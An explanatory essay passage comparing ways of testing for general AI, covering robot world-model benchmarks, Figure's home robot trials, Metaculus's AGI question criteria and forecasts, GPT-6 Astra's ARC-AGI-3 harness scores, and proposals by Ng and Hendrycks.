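*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (Chun-Kai Fan, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two demands more directly. It tested AI models that receive one picture of a robot and an instruction, such as to close a drawer, and generate a video of the robot carrying it out. A robot could use such a model to plan, by generating a few seconds of successful action and then copying them. Jim Fan, a different researcher, is pursuing a similar idea at NVIDIA.

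The WoW-World-Eval benchmark contains 609 examples of robots handling objects and includes two Turing tests. In the first, 13 people tried to tell generated videos from real ones. In the second, an inverse dynamics model, which is software that works out a robot's movements from video, converted each generated video into commands. The researchers then ran the commands on a real robot to see whether it completed the task.

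This second test had nine tasks. The easy ones included putting bread on a plate, the medium ones included taking a cup off a holder, and the hard ones included inserting chopsticks into a bamboo tube.

| Video model | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| WoW-wan | 40.7% |
| WoW-cosmos2 | 18.5% |
| Kling | 9.9% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 8.6% |
| Hailuo | 2.5% |
| CogVideoX, Cosmos-Predict1, Wan2.1 | 0% |

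Hailuo, a commercial video generator, was among the best at fooling people, but its videos almost never worked on the robot. The success percentages are consistent with 81 attempts per model, which would mean Hailuo succeeded twice and WoW-wan 33 times.

The conversion software can't explain most of this gap. When the researchers gave it videos of real robots, the resulting commands succeeded 90% of the time. They list results for four of the nine tasks, none of them from the hard group, so the software may be less reliable with chopsticks. But WoW-wan's videos went through the same software and did far better than Hailuo's.

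A more likely explanation is that people and robots need different things from a video. The viewers' verdicts correlated most strongly with picture quality (0.87 across the models) and then with physical plausibility (0.75). A viewer will accept a video in which the gripper closes a centimetre to the left of the cup's handle, especially if the cup then rises convincingly, but a robot that copies the movement will miss the handle. The video may also show a movement that the real arm can't make. Some models produced cruder mistakes, such as duplicated objects, objects that moved with nothing pushing them, and human arms reaching into the picture.

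Training on robot data helped a great deal. WoW-wan, which adds this training to the general video generator Wan2.1, succeeded in two out of five attempts on the real robot, while Wan2.1 never succeeded. The WoW models belong to the same project as the benchmark, so familiar equipment may have given them some advantage, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Fan and colleagues say that success on the robot is correlated with a model's overall benchmark score, but across the eight models in the table the correlation is only about 0.37, which could easily be due to chance. Hailuo has the highest benchmark score. A test of appearance can also reward doing nothing. When people rated the videos for physical realism, the rules gave a completely still video full marks because nothing in it breaks the laws of physics. In one example, Kling produced a video in which the robot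 stayed where it was instead of following its instruction. A judge might well believe that such a video was real, even though the robot had not closed the drawer.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Public demonstrations of robots mix three kinds of evidence. A teleoperated demonstration shows what the robot's arms and hands can do when a person supplies the intelligence. In a rehearsed demonstration, the robot may control itself, but it has practised in that room or the company has filmed many attempts and released the best. An autonomous trial in a new place, with every failure counted, is much better evidence of general ability.

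Rehearsal is a serious problem because robots often depend on details that people barely notice. A person who can make one bed can make another, but a robot may fail when the bed is higher or closer to the wall. Speakers at a February 2026 robotics event, described in AGI House's newsletter, warned that impressive demonstrations hide how hard it is for robots to work in varied surroundings.

The most informative results from late 2026 come from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced in September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there without new training. The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that a trial counted as a success only if the robot completed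 the whole task.

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report by the Chinese site 爱范儿. Figure had collected no data in the homes beforehand. The site's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) adds that nobody controlled the robots remotely. This puts the trials in the third category, although the company ran them itself and chose the homes.

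Figure also tested the same robots with the same task training, but without first training them on its large collection of recorded human behaviour, and they succeeded only 9% of the time. Learning how people generally do things therefore seems to account for most of the robots' success in an unfamiliar home, much as training on general text helps a language model answer a new question.

A success rate of 56% is impressive for a first visit, but not good enough for a household. If the trials were independent, a robot that had to tidy the living room, fold a towel and make a bed would complete all three about 18% of the time. The homes were new to the robots, but Figure had trained them on all three chores. The coffee test is also harder because it involves hot liquid, an unfamiliar appliance and a householder who may give vague directions, and a home where people live may have more clutter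 than a rented one.

Businesses are already investing in humanoid robots without waiting for higher success rates. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on them to provide a home cleaning service. A paying customer is evidence that the service is useful to someone, but judging the robots' autonomy would require the company to disclose how often a person steps in.

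One reason for the slow progress is a shortage of data. Language models learned from text already on the internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists. Teleoperation can supply training data, but a robot can collect at most 24 hours of it a day, and in practice the figure is about three. NVIDIA has therefore turned to first-person videos recorded by people. According to humanoid.guide, its EgoScale system learned first from 20,000 hours of mostly human video. After another 50 hours of data from sensor gloves and four hours of teleoperation, it could sort cards and handle syringes. In Fortune (2026), Deepak Pathak of the robotics company Skild predicts that robots will spread first in industry and in partly predictable places such as hotels and hospitals, and only later in homes.

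Training a robot by teleoperation doesn't make its later demonstrations less autonomous, just as a person who learned to drive with an instructor can drive alone. Confusion arises only when someone presents a human operator's skill as the robot's own.

### Whether general intelligence needs hands

Many physical tasks require thought. A plumber reaching behind a sink has to work out by touch how the pipe is shaped and why it leaks. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl argue in *Position* that AI with a body is the next fundamental step towards AGI because intelligence depends on perception, action, memory and learning working together. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has defended a similar view for much of his career, points out in *The Case For Embodied Intelligence* that in 1948 Turing had already distinguished between intelligence with and without a body.

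A second argument is that excluding physical manipulation would be inconsistent. If controlling an arm is excluded as robotics, one could also exclude recognising a face or understanding a sentence, since engineers have built separate systems for both. Definitions of AGI that drop every ability a special-purpose system can supply may end up covering only abstract planning and reasoning. Abstract reasoning alone has often been a poor guide to what a machine can do in a real kitchen.

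Tests of physical manipulation also make bluffing difficult, which is a practical reason to value them that doesn't depend on any theory of the mind. GPT-4.5 could answer "idk" to a hard question and still pass as a 19-year-old, but a robot asked to make coffee passes only if it makes the coffee. This advantage applies equally to other tasks with results that can be checked, such as repairing a computer program.

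However, a system without hands could do all the work that people do at desks, such as writing software, preparing a legal case, or designing a drug and directing the people who test it. Calling this system less than generally intelligent because it can't fold a towel would ignore most of what people want to know when they ask whether AGI has arrived. Similarly, a paralysed person who writes by moving their eyes is no less intelligent for being unable to handle objects. Harnad's argument that words get their meaning from contact with things is a reason to want a system to have some connection with the world, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to handle objects.

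Another objection is that a physical test measures the body as well as the mind. The same AI would do much better with sensitive fingers than with a worn two-fingered gripper, and a truck-sized robot would fail the coffee test because it couldn't fit through the front door. A failure could mean that the AI planned badly or that a motor was too weak.

Teleoperation can help distinguish hardware limitations from failures of the AI. If a skilled person can make coffee by controlling the robot remotely and the AI can't, the hardware is good enough and the fault is in the AI. If neither can, the test shows nothing about the AI's intelligence. Science (2015) describes a proposal by Ortiz in which a machine and a human each control a robot arm, perhaps to play with a toy, while talking about what they are doing. A judge rates how human the machine seems. If the judge scored the finished work instead,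 this would be a fair test of competence, because both would be using the same hardware.

Much of the disagreement is about which parts of manipulation count as intellectual. In the stool example, reading the diagram, noticing that something is wrong and deciding how much of the work to undo are intellectual tasks. Pressing a peg into place with the right force seems closer to a physical skill, although it may take a person years to learn. A definition of AGI that covers intellectual tasks should include the first three but need not include pressing the peg.

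An AI can show these abilities without a robot. It could watch through a camera while a person with no experience of the kit follows its instructions exactly, even when they are wrong. To finish the stool, the AI would have to understand the drawings, tell similar screws apart, notice a leg that is on backwards and explain how to remove it. Pilots on the ground have similarly talked passengers through landing an aeroplane. The helper would still supply the grip and the sense of touch, so a pass would not mean that the AI could replace a furniture assembler. A developer who claims that it could should have to test it with a robot in an unfamiliar home.

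## Metaculus's two definitions of general AI

Metaculus, the forecasting site that hosts Barnett's test, also has questions about when AI will become general. Two of them each combine a Turing test with three other tasks, one of which is for a robot to assemble a model car.

This much detail is useful because looser definitions cause arguments that are hard to settle. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Two people could agree on everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether Huang was right.

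### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question asks about something people can check later. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions under which it counts as answered, and Metaculus "resolves" the question when it declares the answer. Some questions are easy to resolve. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the example of the average US petrol price in April 2026, which Metaculus resolved as $4.103 a gallon using a government website.

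No government publishes an arrival date for AGI, so the question writers had to choose tests to stand in for it. Forecasters spread their probability over possible dates, and Metaculus combines their answers. The median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that a system has met the criteria. A forecaster who thinks AGI will arrive in 2027 but that nobody will run the required tests until 2029 should therefore answer 2029.

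### The two sets of conditions

The older question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Seven months later, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) set harder conditions.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 18 January 2020 | 23 August 2020 |
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner silver medal, and do so reliably | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files |
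| Questions | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects (older copies add at least 75% in every subject) |
| Problem solving | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in APPS on the first try |
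| Action | Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people |
| People who can do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

Only the two Turing tests measure resemblance to a human. The other six conditions measure competence, so a machine can meet them while being obviously artificial. Resemblance and competence can conflict, as in Turing's example of the wrong sum. A system that does well on MMLU would have to hide much of its knowledge to pass as human in the Turing test.

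The last row of the table overstates how well people would do. By definition, three-quarters of the students who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile, so that condition is not easy for everyone who goes to college. The general version is far beyond any one person, because no one is a specialist in all 57 subjects that MMLU covers. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates that specialists answering questions in their own fields would average about 90%, and reports that people recruited online averaged about 35%.

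### One system, but sometimes only one success

Both definitions require a single "unified" system. Under the newer question, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or name the parts and report its progress while it assembles the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a collection of specialised programs "cobbled together" to meet the four conditions.

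The requirement was clearer in 2020 than it is now. A chess program and a translation program that share a menu are obviously two systems, but most people would call OpenAI's GPT-Live one product, even though it passes hard questions to a separate text model while it keeps talking. Robots raise the same difficulty. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models several ways to control robots, from commanding the motors directly to giving higher-level instructions. A model that commands the motors is doing the assembly itself. If it tells a separately trained controller to "attach the left wheel", it can still name the wheel and report progress, but the controller supplies most of the manual skill.

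A reasonable criterion would be whether the same combination can do many tasks that its developers didn't prepare it for. That seems closer to the purpose of the clause than counting neural networks.

The general version is also easier in one respect, because a single demonstration is enough for both the Turing test and the model car. This saves developers the cost of building the car dozens of times, but it also lets them count only the attempt that works. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Passing therefore shows that a system can do the task, but not that it can do it reliably. Publishing the number of failed attempts would fix most of this problem. The weak version is stricter on this point because it requires a system that can "reliably" pass its Turing test.

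The general question can also resolve without a demonstration of all four abilities. A "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. Brockman's remark about GPT-6 Astra would not qualify, because he did not mention any of the criteria. A sufficiently specific press release from OpenAI could in principle resolve the question, if Metaculus found it credible.

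### Whether only the Atari game remains

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued that AI had met three of the four conditions for weakly general AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. The remaining condition involves the 1984 Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

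The definition requires a single system, and these are three. One later model could probably repeat all three results, since later models are better than these systems at almost everything. A more serious problem is that none of the results quite matches the wording of its condition.

#### The Loebner-type Turing test

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 Loebner finals, in which four judges each questioned a program and a human for 25 minutes, then moved on to another pair, for four rounds in total. A program could win silver by fooling two of the four judges.

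GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games in San Diego, but those games lasted at most five minutes. GPT-5 won 59% of its 15-minute games, which are closer to what the condition requires. The condition also calls for ten more minutes and judges who are practised at exposing machines. A current model with a good persona might well succeed under those conditions, but the San Diego results can't show whether it would, since neither group of judges consisted of experts. For Turing's game, AGI Society's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of AGI lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

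A panel of four is also too small to show that a machine passes "reliably". A perfect imitator, which each judge would have a 50% chance of mistaking for the human, would fool at least two of the four, and so win, in only 69% of contests. A machine with a 25% chance of fooling each judge would still win 26% of contests. Requiring three wins in a row would exclude most weak machines, but a perfect imitator would manage it only about one time in three. Replacing the panel with a few hundred games would be better.

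*On the Loebner Silver Prize* (2023) describes this as the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which people search for the machine's weaknesses. Less than three years later, Mollick counted it as met.

A separate Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, covered this test. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, and its 791 forecasters had put the chance at 60%. It is unclear whether it later resolved as yes or no. The question is easy to confuse with Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which resolved as "ambiguous". That outcome is not evidence of what AI can or can't do, because the question depended on the Loebner Prize awarding a medal and the contest no longer existed.

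In October 2025, the median forecast from 41 people on Metaculus was that AGI would come 1.33 years after a silver pass. If GPT-4.5's games in early 2025 had counted as that pass, this would have put AGI in mid-2026.

#### Winograd schemas

GPT-3 came very close to meeting this condition but probably fell short. In 2020 its best score was just under 90% on the original collection of Winograd schemas and about 78% on WinoGrande, a larger collection that its creators designed to be harder to solve by word association. The condition requires a "robust" set, and the question's example is WinoGrande.

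Models trained specifically for WinoGrande scored above 90% on it by 2022, but the unified clause would probably exclude such specialised systems. Developers have since moved on to harder tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on the trick questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so it could very likely handle WinoGrande's pronouns too. Of the four conditions, this is the safest to treat as met, and someone could confirm it in an afternoon.

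#### SAT mathematics

The SAT condition requires a score at least as good as those of 75% of students, which was 600 out of 800 in 2016. Blockchain.News describes it as "75% SAT performance", which could also mean getting three-quarters of the questions right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700, at about the 89th percentile, so it met the threshold on either reading.

The condition also requires the system to work only from images of the exam pages, but OpenAI gave GPT-4 the questions as text and added images where a question needed them. Current models can read a photographed page, so they should easily meet this requirement.

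The limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data is harder to meet. Old papers and practice tests are widely available online, and developers seldom disclose exactly what data they train their models on. A commercial model could answer every question correctly and still fail this condition, or its developer might be unable to show that it passed. To comply, a developer would have to find and remove almost every copy of the exam before training.

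The limit is meant to stop a model from succeeding by memory. This was a sensible precaution in 2020, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to AGI Society. FrontierMath's answers are mostly private, and its hardest tier consists of research-level mathematics problems. A model that can solve these does not need to have memorised school algebra. The SAT condition is therefore met in substance, although a strict judge could keep it open indefinitely.

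#### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, jumping over skulls and collecting keys to open doors. The first level has 24 rooms. Most game-playing AI systems of the 2010s learned by trying actions and repeating those that raised their score. This method worked badly in Montezuma's Revenge because the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before earning any points. An untrained system pressing buttons at random dies long before reaching the first key, so it gets no points to learn from.

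In 2018 OpenAI built a system that rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar places, and in some runs it found all 24 rooms. Its training runs used about two billion frames or more. At 60 frames a second, two billion frames is about 9,000 hours of play, roughly 90 times the limit in the Metaculus question. A later method, Go-Explore, saved promising positions and returned to them to explore further. It scored much higher, but its designers had to write rules to decide which positions were interesting.

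Neither system could hold a conversation or take a mathematics exam. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's test of an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, argues that AI had met the definition of weakly general AI in spirit by 2020. Its examples are GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind system that played 57 Atari games. The blogger thinks the question stayed open because it requires a unified system that can learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours. Operator itself had trouble with spatial relationships and contrasting colours, so in 2025 language and game-playing abilities were still not easy to find in one model.

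ARC-AGI-3 provides better evidence about current models. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without written instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

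This suggests that exploring 24 rooms is achievable, although the skulls keep moving while the model decides what to do, which doesn't happen in the puzzles. Slowing the game down would help a model that needs time to think, and it seems to be allowed, because the condition counts the equivalent hours of real-time play. At four decisions a second, ten hours of play would require 144,000 decisions, which is a lot of calls to a large model but affordable for any big developer.

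Before the test, an organiser would need to decide whether the model may have read a walkthrough of the game, since it is supposed to learn from "just visual inputs", and whether it may write and train a small program to play for it. A model that did the latter would have shown considerable ability but would not have learned to play the game itself, so the program should probably not count.

Mollick's account is therefore a good summary of what models can do, but it doesn't help much in deciding when Metaculus should resolve the question. Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest gap, though the Turing test and the SAT would also need new trials or a lenient reading of the rules. Completing a 1984 video game would not help a company sell many more subscriptions, which may be why no one has run this combination of tests yet.

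### The four harder conditions

#### Two hours with photographs and voice messages

The Turing test in the general version resembles a conversation on an ordinary messaging app. The organisers tell the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. Unlike Barnett's test, this one doesn't require expert judges and has no numerical pass mark, so Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed.

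The attachments matter more than the length. A judge could ask both witnesses for a photograph of their kitchen, then for another from the opposite corner with a spoon on the floor. A person can do this in a minute, but the machine has to generate two pictures of the same imaginary kitchen, with the window and the kettle in the right places, and perhaps send a voice message in which the room echoes plausibly. This is a demanding test of consistency, but it also penalises a machine for having no real kitchen to photograph.

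The text-only games in San Diego make a pass more plausible than it was in 2020, but they leave most of this condition untested.

#### The Ferrari

The Ferrari 312 T4 was a Formula One car from 1979. The 1:8 scale model is a little over half a metre long and has many small parts. The robot must work autonomously, following instructions written for people. It may have any "appropriate actuators", so the developers can choose the best arms and hands available, and a poor gripper would not excuse a failure.

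This condition is probably the furthest from being met. Figure's robots completed only 56% of their household trials, and none of those chores involved fitting tiny parts together in the right order. If the kit takes 500 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time but can't repair its mistakes, it would finish the car about once in 150 attempts. Because one demonstration is enough, a company could still pass with that robot by trying repeatedly, though it would use many kits.

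The wording allows an equivalent model or a sufficiently similar demonstration. This is sensible, since nobody should have to find one particular kit from 2021, but the administrators must decide how much simpler the substitute can be. A 40-piece toy car would clearly be too easy. People could reasonably disagree about a flat-packed wardrobe, which has fewer delicate parts but heavier ones.

#### MMLU and its disputed threshold

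MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's o1 averaged about 92% in 2024, so models have been above the 90% average for two years.

Manifold's copy of the question requires at least 75% accuracy in every subject as well as the 90% average, but a copy from 2026 mentions only the average. Either Metaculus removed the 75% minimum or the newer copy leaves it out.

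If only the average counted, a model that scored 91% in 56 subjects could pass with 34% in the last one, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A minimum score in every subject rules this out, which fits the idea of general ability much better.

Mistakes in the benchmark also affect whether a model can reach the minimum. A 2024 review of part of MMLU found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, including wrong answers in the key. If a third of the answers in a subject's key are wrong, someone who knows every correct answer will score about 67% and fail. A model could pass only by reproducing some of the errors, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Correcting the questions would be better than dropping the minimum.

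#### APPS

APPS is a collection of 10,000 programming problems that Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues took from coding websites. The problems have three levels of difficulty, and the condition uses the middle one, "interview". Strict accuracy means a program must pass every test for its problem, and "top-1" means the model submits only one program. Allowing several tries would make the condition much easier, because a model with a 40% chance of success on each independent try would solve a problem at least once in five tries 92% of the time.

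When APPS came out in 2021, the best model its creators tested solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems under these rules. Current models write far more complicated software and would probably have little trouble with these problems. But the condition requires a score on APPS itself, and developers now prefer to report results on harder tests. For example, AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra's 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which can't be converted into an APPS score.

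As with MMLU, mistakes in the benchmark may matter more than the model's ability. Some programming problems have several correct outputs, and a test that accepts only one of them will reject a program that gives another. If this affected more than 10% of the problems, even a perfect programmer could miss the 90% mark.

### What forecasters expect

When the weak question opened in 2020, about 20 forecasters gave a median of around 2050. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median later moved to October 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026. The table shows how both medians have changed since then.

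| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| October 2026 (probably) | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The copy's October 2026 date is uncertain because a July listing shows the same figures. October is more likely, since search listings often keep an old date after a page's text has changed. In that copy, Metaculus gave the middle half of the forecast as 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the weak version, and March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one. The first range probably starts before the date of the copy, but this isn't necessarily a mistake, because the question resolves to the day someone first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges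 accept it much later.

The forecast for weakly general AI slipped by 16 months between June 2025 and June 2026, while models improved rapidly. Mollick remarked in March 2026 that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, 2026). If all that's missing is somebody willing to run an Atari test, better models don't necessarily bring the date closer, and every year without a test pushes it back. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the general forecast also slipped, by three years during 2025. Forecasters had probably also become more doubtful about AI progress as a whole.

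In the second half of 2026, both forecasts moved to earlier dates. By December, the Metaculus forecast for the general version was 15 April 2030, back to within two weeks of the February 2025 forecast. Over those 22 months, the expected wait had fallen from about five years to a little over three.

Answers to another question on the site suggest that some forecasters don't take the name "general AI" literally. The question is how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, will appear. In the October copy, the median answer was 28 months. Counting from September 2027, this gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. The October 2025 figures also put superintelligence first, in mid-2030, with general AI following in June 2033.

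Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and the superintelligence question had 357 forecasters compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, a superintelligent machine should be able to do whatever a general one can. The most likely explanation is that forecasters expect the general AI definition to be met only once a suitable robot exists or someone organises the tests, long after machines have the necessary intellectual abilities.

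Some traders worry about the opposite error. In April 2026, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a very small market, gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the general question will not deserve to be called AGI. The market's creator imagines a rigid model that meets all four conditions but can't develop new abilities for itself. Such a model could build the Ferrari and answer the virology questions, then make no progress in its first month at an unfamiliar job. The four conditions would not reveal this, because the longest time limit stated in any of them is two hours.

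## Open questioning, fixed benchmarks and real work compared

There are three main ways to test whether a system is generally intelligent. A judge can ask it anything, as in Turing's test. An organiser can write a fixed list of tasks with pass marks, as Metaculus did. Or an employer can give it real work and see whether the results are good enough to use.

Whether a model seems generally intelligent can depend heavily on the kind of test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which prompted Jensen Huang to say AGI had arrived, solved nearly all of one well-known set of puzzles. But a research group that gave it ordinary office work would have rejected or revised everything it produced.

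### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

Researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI. When AGI Society reviewed Huang's claim on 10 September 2026, it therefore assessed Astra against many proposed tests, including Turing's game, the coffee test and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do jobs that people are paid for.

Astra's results were strong but uneven. Besides its near-perfect result on FrontierMath, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Nobody had directly tested Astra on other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. The missing results don't show that it lacks those abilities, but they matter more for a claim that it is generally intelligent than for a claim about mathematics.

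AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found it.

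### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on a 99.9% score on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unfamiliar puzzles are a reasonable way to measure part of that ability.

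ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a second score of 62.7% for the same model. The difference comes from the harness, the software that controls which tools a model can use and what information it retains between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

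| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's harness at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest. So most of its failures in the standard harness seem to come from losing track of earlier work rather than from being unable to solve the puzzles. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

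The harness only preserves reasoning that the model has already done, so Constantin goes too far in attributing the 99.9% to the harness rather than the model. People playing the same puzzles remember their last move without writing it down, so the higher figure is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The lower figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same minimal interface.

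Constantin is right, however, that a comparison that spread after the launch was misleading. It compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. This makes the comparison demanding, because it excludes people who failed the level. With OpenAI's harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than this median.

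ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says he thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence. He says the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

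### Free judges who score ability

A judge who is free to choose the questions isn't limited to one kind of puzzle. Two proposals keep this feature of Turing's game but don't require the machine to pass as human.

In 2024 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser proposed a "Strong Turing Test", in which judges must prefer the system's answers to an expert's. The system can be obviously artificial. This is a much higher standard than Barnett's, under which an AI only has to seem more human than a fifth of the confederates. It may also be higher than AGI requires, because a system asked about medicine, tax law and plumbing would have to outdo a specialist in each field, and none of those specialists could do the others' jobs.

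The test's weakness is that judges may prefer an incorrect answer. A judge who knows little about tax may choose a clear, confident answer over an expert's cautious one, even if the confident answer would lead to a fine. Expert judges would reduce this problem, and so would questions whose answers someone can check later. Judges may also recognise the machine's style and favour or penalise it. Organisers could ask both sides to write in the same format, though the machine would then have to imitate a little after all.

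Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed testing work instead of answers. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, calls his version the Turing-AGI Test:

1. The test subject is either an AI or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it beforehand. The subject might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback.
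3. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng gives two reasons for keeping the work secret. Developers who know a benchmark's questions end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. Any fixed set of questions also covers only a small part of intelligence, whereas a judge can follow up wherever the subject seems weak. Several days of training and feedback also test whether a system can learn on the job, something none of the Metaculus conditions tests.

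The proposal leaves open how many jobs the AI has to do. A system that can do 80% of remote jobs would pass a test on one randomly chosen job 80% of the time, but would pass ten in a row only 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that a system can do at least 90% of them, an organiser would need to see it pass 29 randomly chosen jobs in a row. At three days per job, this would take 87 days of work by the machine and a similar amount by the human professionals.

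A requirement that a machine do "as well as a skilled human" also needs a margin, because a machine exactly as good as a professional would do worse about half the time by chance. The organisers could test several professionals to see how much skilled people differ, and require the machine to fall within that range.

### A score for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead lists what a general intelligence must be able to do. It defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities.

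"A Definition of AGI" bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", and a score of 100% means AGI. Each ability is divided into smaller ones. Mathematics, for example, is made up of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2% each.

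| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
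| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe events without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text in 60 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A system either meets Metaculus's four conditions or doesn't, and two of them name particular collections of questions, MMLU and APPS. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe kinds of task, so that evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. To catch a model that has memorised the answers, they recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones. They leave out motor skills, such as assembling Metaculus's model Ferrari, because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

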